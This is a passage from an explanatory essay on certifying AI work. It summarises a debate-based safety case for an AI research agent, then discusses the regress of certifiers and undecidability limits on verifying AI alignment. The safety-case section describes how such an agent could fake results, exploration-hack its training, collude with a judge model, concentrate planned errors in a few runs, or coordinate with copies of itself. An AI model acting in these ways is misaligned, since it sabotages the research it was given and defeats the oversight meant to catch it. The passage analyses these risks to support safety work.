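All of these methods leave some errors, so whether a certificate is good enough depends on what happens when it is wrong. The payroll company can correct an overpayment next month, but it can't take back an email that discloses everyone's salary. Long chains of work also need a lower error rate at each step. If each of twenty steps has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the chain is right at least 80% of the time, even if the errors are related.

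*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl and colleagues, examines this problem for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here the agent is slightly better than people at research and works in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a question, works for about 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The argument that it can't do serious harm depends on four claims.

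The first claim is that debate training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play. The company could show that further training no longer changes much, but a model might be exploration hacking, which means deliberately avoiding a winning strategy so that training doesn't reinforce it. One proposed test freezes one debater and trains its opponent further to see whether the frozen debater starts losing. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably, and call this a major gap.

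Next, debaters who play this well must give wrong answers in only a small share of cases. The sketch relies on the debate theory described earlier, in which a debate reproduces the result of a complete review that would be impractical to carry out. But even a complete review could be wrong. A debater might use one word in different senses in different parts of an argument, so that every part is true but the conclusion doesn't follow. Some good research decisions also rest on experience that is hard to put into an argument. The plan also uses a model to imitate the human judges, and that model could misrepresent their views or collude with the agent.

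The error rate must also stay low after training ends. It may rise if the agent meets unfamiliar questions in use, or if the agent behaved well only because it was in training. In the sketch, the company therefore keeps training the agent throughout deployment, putting every answer and action through a debate and regularly retraining the agent on the results. A bad action can still do harm before the next retraining. If one decision can cost at most $100 and retraining happens every 1,000 decisions, up to $100,000 is at risk between retrainings, so this works only where losses of that size are acceptable.

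The final claim is that the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as possible and that effective sabotage takes at least Z bad actions. They compare Z with the number of bad actions the agent can take in one run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, 0.1% of actions are bad and Z is 10. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in ten million. But an agent that plans its errors could concentrate them, making ten in every tenth run and none in the others, and still average 0.1%. That average is therefore compatible with sabotage in up to 10% of runs. Ruling this out requires a limit on the errors in each run, not just on the average.

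The company also trains a checker and uses a paper only if it survives several debates in a row. This helps against random errors, but a flaw that human judges consistently overlook could survive every debate. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop the agent from spreading sabotage over many runs, but copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

Buhl and colleagues don't think current techniques can make this argument strong. They also limit it to settings where serious harm requires many bad actions. If a single action could be catastrophic, a low error rate wouldn't be enough, because learning from the error afterwards would be too late.

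*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while AI researchers often write one after development to justify deployment. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism because its argument covers the setting and the training. However, it lists three ways the agent could cause harm and analyzes only research sabotage in detail.

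### Does every certifier need a certifier?

Each of these conditions relies on something else that could be wrong. For example, an audit needs a competent auditor, and someone has to confirm that the agent can't edit the tests. A critic can object that every certifier needs its own certifier, so no certificate has a firm foundation.

Some trust always remains, but the amount can shrink at each level. Suppose 300 audits find no errors, but the auditor may overlook some. If the auditor catches a share d of the accepted errors, the upper bound on the error rate becomes about 1%/d. This is 1.25% if the auditor catches 80% of them and 2% if the auditor catches half. An operator who can tolerate 2% therefore needs only good evidence that the auditor catches at least half of the errors, which is much easier to obtain than evidence that the auditor is perfect.

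This reply fails for a type of error that the auditor never catches. If the auditor and the tests misread the holiday rule in the same way, d is zero for that error and the bound doesn't cover it. Adding auditors with the same misreading doesn't help.

Checking can also get simpler at each level. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to read far less than the whole proof, and nobody had to certify the AI that found it. The chain of checks then ends with a few things people can examine directly, though they can still make mistakes about them.

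Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that the regress can't end this way for a fully general AI system. The argument starts with Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, for any program X, we can build a new program that runs X and then emails everyone's salary. The new program sends the email only if X eventually stops. A perfect detector of salary emails could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

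Considering only finite computers doesn't fully solve the problem. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that an algorithm can in principle check one fixed finite system, though this may take impractically long. But a theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot implies that no algorithm can confirm every safety statement that holds for all finite systems. If a system can rewrite itself, no algorithm can always determine whether it will still be safe after the next change. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI wouldn't solve the problem, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would have to be just as general, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end.

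These results rule out a practical verifier that is both sound and complete for every possible system. A sound but incomplete verifier is usually enough, because an engineer can choose which systems to build and reject anything the verifier can't confirm. For example, in proof-carrying code, a program comes with a proof that it follows a safety rule. Finding the proof may be hard, but checking it is routine, and the recipient refuses any program without one. Another approach, called shielding, puts a simpler component between the agent and the world to block actions that might break a rule.

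A supervisor has to be as general as the agent only if it must decide every question about the agent's behaviour. For example, a proof checker can check a proof submitted by an AI mathematician even though it can't predict what the AI will do next.

Gumbau Mezquita also discusses proof-carrying code and shielding, but regards them as permanent sacrifices of some generality, speed or exactness rather than as solutions. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of that sacrifice is acceptable. Requiring a payroll program to take a form that a machine can check sacrifices little, since nobody needs the program to do anything unexpected. The sacrifice is much greater for an agent that people want to do open-ended research or improve its own code. Its developers would have to either refuse every change they couldn't verify, including many safe ones, or accept changes that the old certificate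 no longer covers.
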